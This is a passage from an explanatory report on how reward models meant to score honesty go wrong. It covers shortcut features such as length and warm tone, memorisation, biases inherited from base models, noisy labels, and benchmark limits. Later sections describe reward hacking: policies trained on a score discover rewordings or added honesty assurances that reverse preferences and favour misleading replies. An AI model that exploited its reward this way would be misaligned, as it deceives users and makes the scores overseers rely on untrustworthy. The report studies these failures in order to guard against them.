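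Researchers call this shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) defines it as reliance on correlations that predict the training labels but don't match the intended task. Its examples for reward models include length, formatting, confident phrasing and stock expressions.

### How a slight tilt in the data becomes a strong preference

A reward model may give higher scores to responses with jargon without rewarding the jargon itself, since experts use more jargon and may also give better answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, which was length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. Three people compared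 each pair, and the researchers scored the same pairs with four reward models.

The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50%, and only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

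All four reward models were trained on the same public preference data, so the researchers looked there for the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have come from other strengths of those responses, but the reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference for jargon itself. Similarly, a reward model trained to score honesty could learn to reward hedging if honest responses in its data contained slightly more of it than dishonest ones.

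### What a reward model memorises

A network can also fit a label without learning anything that applies to other pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how often this happens. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM, the dataset of 100-point ratings, and 137,000 from Community Alignment, in which people choose the best of four responses from the same model.

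For each dataset, they trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters 25 times, on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept all of one person's pairs together, so that the network couldn't learn a person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest. A pair's memorisation score is

average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was held out

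If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.05, and the network could have worked out the answer from other pairs. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the score is 0.65, and the network has mostly memorised the answer.

The researchers then described every response by 84 features, such as complexity, politeness and whether it refused the request, and examined which differences between two responses were associated with memorisation. They found three patterns.

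**Easy pairs.** Reward models seem to memorise even the clear cases, which one would hope they learn as general rules. The more strongly a person preferred the chosen response, the better the model did on that pair if it had trained on it. When the pair was held out, a strong preference hardly helped, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss is responsible, because a model can safely lower it by widening gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. A simpler explanation for PRISM is that the researchers included the strength of preference in the training loss, but they found the same pattern in Community Alignment, where they didn't include it.

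Reward models also learn traces of how their dataset was made. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of whether a pair was memorised. The reward models had learned to favour the style of models that people generally liked, so they had to memorise the pairs in which a less popular model won. On the Community Alignment dataset, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

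The reward models applied some cues too widely. On unseen pairs, they relied on length, complexity and compliance with the request. They had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which people preferred a one-word response.

Learning a language model's style instead of the value would be a particular problem for an honesty score. If one language model wrote most of the honest responses in the data, a reward model could learn to recognise its headings and frequent phrases. The reward model would do well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but would wrongly favour a dishonest answer that a different model wrote in the same style.

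The experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary reward models memorise, because Verhoeven and colleagues made three passes through the data instead of the usual one, even though their reward models did best on held-out pairs after one pass. However, they updated only about 2% of the network's parameters, which tends to reduce memorisation. A smaller check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but that model is still small. The results are also correlational, and each pair was held out only five times, so the scores for individual pairs are rough.

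### When the score contradicts the label

Some labels have no effect on a reward model even after it is trained on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on other preference data, and the second was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed the reward score with the others held constant.

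Training on Anthropic's data mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points before the training and raised it by 2.09 afterward, while the amount that eloquence raised the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But the trained model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the annotators before the training but not after it.

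When a reward model disagrees with its labels, the labels may be at fault. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked as the annotators had, but on only 34% of the pairs that neither version ranked that way. These figures exclude the many pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference. Revel and colleagues think noisy labels are part of the cause, and when they read the pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the two responses apart. Both versions may also have learned a meaning of "harmless" that differs from the annotators'. A reward model that contradicts a quarter of its labels may therefore be correcting labeling mistakes, departing from what the annotators actually judged, or doing some of each.

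A second test gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. A language model reworded 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features examined, only positivity of tone had a significant effect. When the rewording made the preferred response less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 12% to 13%. The effect is small, but it favours response A, which has a warm tone and a misleading omission.

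### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Unlike the studies so far, the token study mentioned earlier, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, didn't start with a list of suspected features. Its first question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and it scored about 128,000 possible answers with reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 with those built on Google's Gemma 2.

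Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom" and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code.

Some scores look like more harmful shortcuts. Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", came close to the bottom of the list. The researchers suggest that these words appear unusually often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so the reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. They also compared the scores with votes from a website where 12,515 people had ranked about 7,500 things and concepts. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the human voters and around 6,600th on average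 among the reward models. The voters weren't a representative sample and saw pictures with each item, but these factors can't easily explain such a large difference.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in two of the ten models for questions about the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". Word frequency has a large effect on how a language model predicts text but little to do with what people prefer, so the researchers suspected that the scores still partly reflected the original language models.

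### Leanings inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this suspicion with dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). They wrote 54 prompts asking for the best or worst thing, used ten reward models to score the words as responses, and ranked the words by score.

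When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one only about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. The Llama models' top ten had more communion words than agency words, at 3.7 to 2.3 on average, but the Gemma models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words.

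The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To compare two language models, they computed a score for each token from the probability p that the first gives it and the probability q that the second gives it:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The log difference alone would be misleading. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten million, the log difference is 4.6, although both models would almost never write it. Multiplying by the average probability reduces the token's score to almost nothing. But if Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is −0.63, and users would notice the difference. In all 21 comparisons between Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap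 generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference was largest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 training steps, and then persisted. When they repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference.

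Even that amount wasn't always enough. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either of the other two. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

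These numbers are large compared with what a developer might collect for a single value. The privacy reward model described earlier, for example, learned from 3,516 annotations. An honesty reward model trained on so few labels could depend heavily on its base model when scoring responses that the labels don't clearly settle. This is uncertain, because none of these experiments used labels for a single value, and we can't infer from a preference for "freedom" over "love" how a reward model would weigh an omission against a kind tone.

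One-word answers are also limited evidence because chat assistants rarely give them, and a word that scores badly alone may do no harm in a sentence. The earlier token study found similar patterns when it searched for longer strings with high and low scores, but many of these were ungrammatical mixtures of words and code. The controlled training runs used only small models. The difference between families also appears in finished reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain it. But all of these base models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different leanings.

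### Whose opinions the scores resemble

A leaning can also bring a reward model closer to the opinions of some groups of people than to those of others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. She used each model to score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages with the same formula that Bradley–Terry uses for two responses, and compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

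How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups matched best were largely the same across models. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for income groups. The closest matches included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

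Describing a person in the prompt, for example by sex or age, barely brought the scores closer to that person's group. Most reward models did better without the description.

Part of this result may come from converting the scores into percentages, since their units are arbitrary. If one model scores "yes" 0.1 points above "no" and another scores it 3 points above, the first gap becomes 52% to 48% and the second 95% to 5%, although both models favour the same answer. A model with narrow gaps will therefore seem to match any group that is evenly divided. If some groups are more divided than others on most questions, several such models would also rank the groups alike, even if their scores didn't reflect any group's opinions. The consistent ranking is a reason to check whose views a reward model favours, but it doesn't prove that these models favour Southerners.

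### What the remedies have fixed

Developers can write training pairs that break the correlation between a shortcut and the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

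| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method made things worse for sycophancy and lists because the reward models hadn't already favoured them more than people did. Every new pair put the feature in the losing response, which taught the network to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. For honesty, a developer could instead use pairs that match in length and tone and differ only in whether the response mentions the flaw. Other pairs could contain equally honest responses of different lengths, labelled as ties. Balancing the data may not be enough, since the token study cites earlier work in which reward models still favoured length after researchers had balanced it.

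An easier approach leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores for length. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each extra word. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also describes a regression method, which assumes that a score is the sum of a true score and a term that depends only on length. It estimates the length term and subtracts it. But if honest responses are longer, the regression also removes some of the reward for honesty. In the four invented pairs, it would penalise response B for the extra words it uses to explain the flaw.

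Lamparth and colleagues tested the regression method on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to different prompts were pooled. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models now tended to score shorter responses higher. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, in reward models whose training had already targeted length bias, a correction left the correlation with length about the same in three and raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in a fourth.

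Removing one shortcut can also make another more important. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a policy, its answers became shorter but overconfident. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and concluded that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone rather than moved to another feature.

Collecting more preference data has narrowed the differences between base models, at least for agency and communion in Llama and Gemma. But more data doesn't separate honesty from length if the two are also correlated in the new data. Choosing another base model replaces one set of leanings with another, as the Qwen results suggest. Training two base models on the same labels may be more useful. If the resulting reward models rank some responses differently, the labels didn't determine that ranking, and the developer could send those responses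 to annotators.

Most of these remedies also require someone to identify the shortcut first. *DynaCF* criticises many existing methods for relying on features that researchers define in advance. Length and jargon are obvious features to check, but few developers would think to write pairs that correct for the month an annotator was recruited.

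## Testing whether a reward model tracks a value

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on labels they kept out of training. High accuracy is weak evidence that a score measures honesty, because a score based only on length can also be accurate, as it was on the four invented pairs. Four properties matter, and a reward model can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it means for an honesty score |
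|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out labels | On new pairs, the response that annotators called more honest scores higher |
| Stability under rewording | B stays ahead of A when somebody rewords both without changing their meaning |
| Validity on separating cases | B stays ahead of A even if A is longer, warmer and better written |
| Usefulness for training | A policy trained on the score becomes more honest |

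The Madrid group's coherence is a version of agreement, averaged over people. The argument's third premise does not strictly include usefulness for training, because a score can rank responses correctly even if a model trained on it learns slowly.

### How the standard benchmarks work

*RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first public benchmark for reward models. A reward model gets a point for each pair of responses in which it scores the better one higher. The pairs cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In some specially written pairs, the worse response has a subtle but checkable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so these pairs depend less on an annotator's taste than ordinary preference labels do.

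Reward models now score so highly on this benchmark that it hardly separates the best ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 11 models, of which eight scored above 90% and the best reached 93.6%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version because most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it. Part of the drop comes from the number of wrong responses. If a reward model ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the right response above all three only 73% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a model is less likely to have trained on them.

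One of the six categories, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Similarly, if B and the harsher response C are equally honest, their honesty scores should be close together and well above A's.

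In June 2025 the highest RewardBench 2 score was 77.2%, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as an LLM judge. Scores have since risen. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports 87.0% for the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Skywork AI trained on its curated labels, and 83.0% for a smaller one. Larger models don't always score higher. The best 32-billion-parameter model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scored 74.4%, and the paper's smallest models scored between 22% and 36%.

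Factuality is the category closest to honesty. Malik and colleagues got some of its wrong answers by prompting language models to include subtle errors. They kept a response only if two other language models agreed on whether it was accurate. Response A might contain no false sentences, so it could count as accurate. A reward model could therefore score perfectly on factuality and still prefer A to B.

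### Social values and benchmark rank

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a high score on the first RewardBench carries over to social values. Their 27 models included 16 dedicated reward models. The other 11 were chat models trained directly on preferences, and an implied reward can be calculated from each.

Most datasets about social values don't come as pairs of responses, so the researchers converted five of them:

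- **Gretel** has 1,183 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response.
- **Moral Stories** has 1,000 situations with one action that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. In one, a man who can't find his toothbrush either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The prompt doesn't state the norm.
- **ETHICS** supplied 24,920 pairs covering five kinds of moral judgement, such as whether an excuse is reasonable.
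- **StereoSet** supplied 2,123 pairs in which one sentence continues a short text with a stereotype and the other contradicts the stereotype.
- **WinoGender** has sentences about people at work that differ only in the pronoun, with 240 pairs for each comparison, such as "she" against "he".

The first three have right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. For the last two, they measured only which way a model leaned. The table shows the rank correlations between RewardBench scores and these results. A positive figure for stereotypes means that models ranked higher on RewardBench tended to avoid stereotypes more.

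| Result on the social tests | All 24 models with a RewardBench score | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The −0.37 correlation mostly reflects a difference between the two types of model, so it isn't good evidence that better reward models are more sexist. The chat models were close to neutral on gender, while the dedicated reward models gave higher scores to gender stereotypes, whatever their rank. Among the dedicated models alone, the correlation was slightly positive and could easily be chance. The overall correlation also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

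The 0.56 correlation for race comes largely from differences between families of base models. When the researchers compared models only with others in the same family, the correlation disappeared (−0.06). A developer who moves to a higher-ranked reward model built on the same base therefore has little reason to expect fewer racial stereotypes. This fits the earlier finding that reward models inherit leanings from their base models.

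### Averages that hide opposite biases

An older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters looks almost perfectly neutral on StereoSet as a whole. It preferred the sentence that contradicts the stereotype in 49% of pairs. The results for each type of stereotype are quite different. (Ghazaryan and Dönmez report log-odds, which the table converts to percentages.)

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the sentence that contradicts it |
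|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model's preference for stereotypes about gender and profession cancels its preference against those about race and religion. The figure for religion is uncertain because it rests on only 78 pairs, but the other three clearly differ from 50%. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models also significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the opposite.

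Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, chose "she" over "he" in 51% of WinoGender pairs, making it the most neutral of the five models that the researchers studied closely. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five, contradicting them in only 33% of pairs. The WinoGender figure measures the overall choice between pronouns, so a model that favoured "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could score as neutral even though its preferences were stereotyped.

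An honesty score could have biases that cancel in the same way. It might be too high for flattering omissions and too low for polite understatement, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't show either bias.

### When the test itself is at fault

On some of the moral questions, strong reward models seemed to do worse than guessing. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model with the highest RewardBench score of the 24, chose the more pleasant of two situations only 42% of the time and the morally acceptable action 48% of the time. A reader could take this as evidence that the model had learned nothing about everyday morality.

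Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced the result to their own test. The prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the reward model scored a description of an action as the response. No chat assistant would answer that way, so both candidates were poor replies. When they changed the prompt to ask for a description of a morally acceptable action, INF-ORM's accuracy on properly matched pairs rose from 39% to 99.6%. A similar change raised its accuracy on pleasant situations from 42% to 69%.

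The researchers had also paired neighbouring items with opposite labels, but in about half of the pairs on acceptable actions, the two texts described unrelated situations. Most of these mismatches involved long Reddit posts, which had no matching partner. When the researchers scored these posts separately, all five models stayed fairly close to chance with either prompt, so the models do seem to be weak at judging them.

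The format also explains why InternLM2, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, seemed to penalize stereotypes so strongly that it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to 13%. Batch size affected results too. Scoring identical inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of the WinoGender choices, because some gaps between scores were as small as the numerical noise in the computation.

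Somebody testing an honesty score could easily make the same mistake by giving the reward model the question "Is this reply honest?" with response A as the answer. The reward model learned to score replies to users, so the test should give it the author's actual question followed by response A.

### How accuracy can hide bad labels

Wu tested how wrong training labels affect reward models. He swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's training comparisons, but left the test labels unchanged. He trained two networks on these comparisons, one with 86 million parameters and the other, a version of Gemma 2, with 2 billion.

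The manuscript example shows why accuracy might barely change. If 77% of annotators call B more honest, swapping a random tenth of the labels still leaves about 72% favouring B. The best-fitting score gap shrinks, but B scores higher until half the labels are swapped.

| Labels swapped | Manuscript example: labels favouring B | Manuscript example: best-fitting gap | Wu's smaller network: accuracy lost (points) |
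|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 1.21 | – |
| 10% | 72% | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 61% | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

The average gap in Wu's experiment fell much faster than accuracy did. It halved after about 16% of the labels were swapped in the smaller network's training data, and after about 33% in the larger network's. Wu treats this as a loss of half the reward signal, which is a little too strong, because if every gap shrank by half, a developer could restore them by doubling them.

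The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller network chose differently on 11% of the test pairs than it did when trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, it must have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of the pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. Some of these reversals may come from ordinary variation between training runs. Still, two reward models can disagree on one pair in nine while having almost the same accuracy, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the disagreement.

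The damage from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu compared swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps and on the 30% with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-gap pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping the narrow-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on narrow-gap pairs, so random swaps may understate the damage from real labeling errors.

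Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the response that each reward model scored highest among N of them, for increasing values of N. Wu measured true quality using the scores of the reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with that model raised quality by 0.335 points, while selecting with the model trained on half-swapped labels did not raise it, even though that model's own scores rose with N.

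The lack of any gain is expected, because swapping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. The winning score still rises with N, whatever it measures, because the highest of a larger set of random numbers is higher on average. For 64 draws from a normal distribution, the highest averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Developers therefore can't use a reward model's own scores as evidence that selection is working. Wu's clean reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and he did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

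Even for the network trained on pure noise, scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Some length bias can therefore arise without labels that favour long answers.

### Finding the bad labels

Developers can look for wrong labels directly. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The best method scored each pair of responses with six public reward models and removed the pair if most of them gave the higher score to the response labeled worse. Policies trained on the remaining pairs earned a higher average reward on all four datasets than policies trained with any other method. Reversing the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs worked less well on every dataset, and worse than no cleaning on three of them.

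Those average rewards came from another reward model, which may simply have favored the same responses as the committee. The method is also risky when the labels concern a single value. Six general-purpose reward models might well score A's warm praise above B's criticism. Their votes would then remove the labels that could teach a new reward model that a flattering omission is dishonest. It would be safer to send the suspect pairs back to people who have seen the manuscript.

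### Rewordings that reverse a preference

A reward model that measures honesty should give similar scores to two replies that mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by altering RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially across the reward models tested. The more artificial changes often pushed accuracy below chance, but natural ones also caused large drops.

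*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports a more determined search for failures. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and found the five words or word pieces in each response that most affected the score. They had GPT-4o reword the text at those points without changing its meaning, and repeated this until the preference reversed or they reached 15 rounds.

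| Reward model | Anthropic data: correct preferences reversed | TruthfulQA: correct preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 63% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 64% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 60% |

The 8-billion-parameter model is the one that scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee stability.

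These figures describe the worst rewording that a search could find. Ordinary rewording does much less harm. In the earlier test on Anthropic's data, it lowered a reward model's agreement with the labels by only three points. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning or tone of some replies. But the worst case matters because training a policy to get high scores is also a search for wordings that raise them.

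The TruthfulQA figures are harder to interpret. Before any rewording, the two Skywork models scored the "truthful" answer higher in only 28% of pairs. The researchers had labelled an answer as worse if its wording and meaning were too far from a reference answer, but such an answer can still be true. The low starting accuracy may therefore partly reflect bad labels. The reversals also concern only the minority of pairs that the models ranked as expected before rewording.

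In another test, the researchers added a sentence to each response without changing the rest. They added a warning to the better response that it might be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the worse one that it was helpful and safe. On Anthropic's data, this reversed 36% of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's correct preferences and 76% of Beaver's. The additions aren't quite neutral, since such a warning arguably makes a response worse. Even so, adding a claim of trustworthiness to a misleading response shouldn't raise its honesty score much.

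Training can reduce the problem. *reWordBench* found that training a reward model to be more robust to paraphrases also made it more robust to other changes. Correcting the scores afterwards seems less reliable. The reversal-test study included a small add-on, trained to adjust the 8-billion-parameter model's scores based on the model's internal activity. On Anthropic's data, the add-on restored the right choice in 81% of the pairs reversed by an added sentence, but in only 21% of those reversed by paraphrasing.

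### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time. One reward model scores B 1 point higher than A, so the variance of its rewards is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1², or 0.16. Another scores B only 0.1 points higher, so the variance is 0.0016. Both rank the two responses correctly, so their accuracy is the same. But in a simple version of reinforcement learning, the odds of writing B initially grow ten times more slowly with the second model. Razin and colleagues prove a more general lower limit on the time a policy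 needs to improve by a given amount. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that limit tenfold.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 would fix this example. Razin and colleagues rule this out by putting all their reward models on the same scale, so what matters is which replies a reward model scores far apart. An honesty score might put B far above a reply that invents a publisher's offer, but only slightly above A. If the policy never invents offers, the wide gap has no effect on its training.

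To test the theory, the researchers treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained other reward models to predict its preferences. Some learned from responses the policy had written, and others from responses by other models. They also built a reward model that ranked all responses correctly but gave them scores that were close together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
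|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' responses | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, narrow gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. One learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. But with longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned models than it did when the policy trained on it directly, and under the learned models it sometimes fell.

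Accuracy still matters, but benchmarks may measure it on the wrong responses. The reward model trained only on other models' responses would score well on a benchmark, with 76% accuracy, but it was right only 59% of the time about the policy's own responses. After one pass, a combination of variance and accuracy predicted the true improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These results come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to make the point.

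Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the largest true gains, because the model was inaccurate.

Malik and colleagues found a similar difference between two ways of using a score. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. This is a favourable case for accuracy, since best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, not on the size of the gaps between scores.

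In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark scores separated poor reward models from decent ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50% to 68% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

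### A set of checks for an honesty score

A developer could start by giving new annotators new manuscripts and collecting several labels per pair. If annotators typically split 77 to 23, even a perfect reward model can match only 77% of individual labels, so 75% would be an excellent result. But 75% would be poor on pairs where nearly all annotators agree. The developer should also calculate how well length alone predicts the labels.

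The next check tests whether the reward model responds to honesty itself or to features that often accompany it, such as length and tone. For each author's question, writers could produce honest and misleading replies in every combination of long or short and warm or cool. The developer would then compare the honest replies with the misleading ones and report each combination separately. Here are some invented results.

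| The misleading reply is | Honest reply scores higher |
|---|---|
| Shorter and cooler | 96% |
| Shorter and warmer | 88% |
| Longer and cooler | 70% |
| Longer and warmer | 46% |

The score does no better than chance when response A is both longer and warmer than B, which could easily happen, even though its average is 75%. Each row has 100 pairs, so the last figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is precise enough to show the problem.

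A sharper test keeps the two replies fixed and changes the manuscript. A reward model that tracks honesty should score the reply that names a serious flaw higher when the book has that flaw, and the reply that praises the book higher when the book is good and has no such flaw. The replies' length, tone and vocabulary stay the same, so a reward model that relies only on them will fail. The developer should compare how the two replies rank under each manuscript, not their scores across manuscripts. The prompt has to include the manuscript or an accurate summary of it.

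To check stability, writers could produce ten versions of A and ten of B, and other people could confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. One of the versions should open with a promise to be completely honest. Scoring the 20 replies gives 100 comparisons between an A and a B, and the share in which B scores higher shows how stable the result is under ordinary changes in wording. The highest-scoring version of A should also be checked separately, since a policy in training will tend to find it. If it scores higher than every version of B, the policy could learn to mislead authors in exactly those words.

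The developer should run all these tests at least twice with slightly different instructions, and once more with nothing changed, to see how much of the result is noise.

Before training, the developer should also collect replies from the policy. If the policy almost always writes something like A, the few replies that mention the flaw need to score clearly higher than A. A small best-of-N trial can then show whether the score is useful. The policy writes 16 replies to each of 200 authors, and people compare the highest-scoring reply with one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. They should judge only honesty and need to have read the manuscript, or they may miss the same omission that the reward model missed.

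## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training a policy to raise the score favors both kinds of response. So the argument's fourth premise, that the ordering still holds after this training, can be false even if the reward model ranks ordinary responses well.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

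Suppose a policy writes many replies to the author, and each reply's score is its true honesty plus an error. Honesty and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over all replies, the errors average zero. But among replies that score 4, honesty and error each average 2, because few replies score that high without a positive error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, the share of an above-average score that reflects true quality is

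Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

In the example, the share is a half. If the errors had three times the variance of honesty, the share would be a quarter. In both cases, picking higher scores picks more honest replies, but fewer than one would expect from the scores.

Now suppose one reply in 100 also contains a phrase that the reward model badly overrates, such as an opening promise to be completely honest. The phrase always adds at least 10 points, and it adds more than 20 a quarter of the time, more than 40 a sixteenth of the time and more than 100 one time in 100. These errors are heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. The table shows the average score and honesty of the best of N replies.

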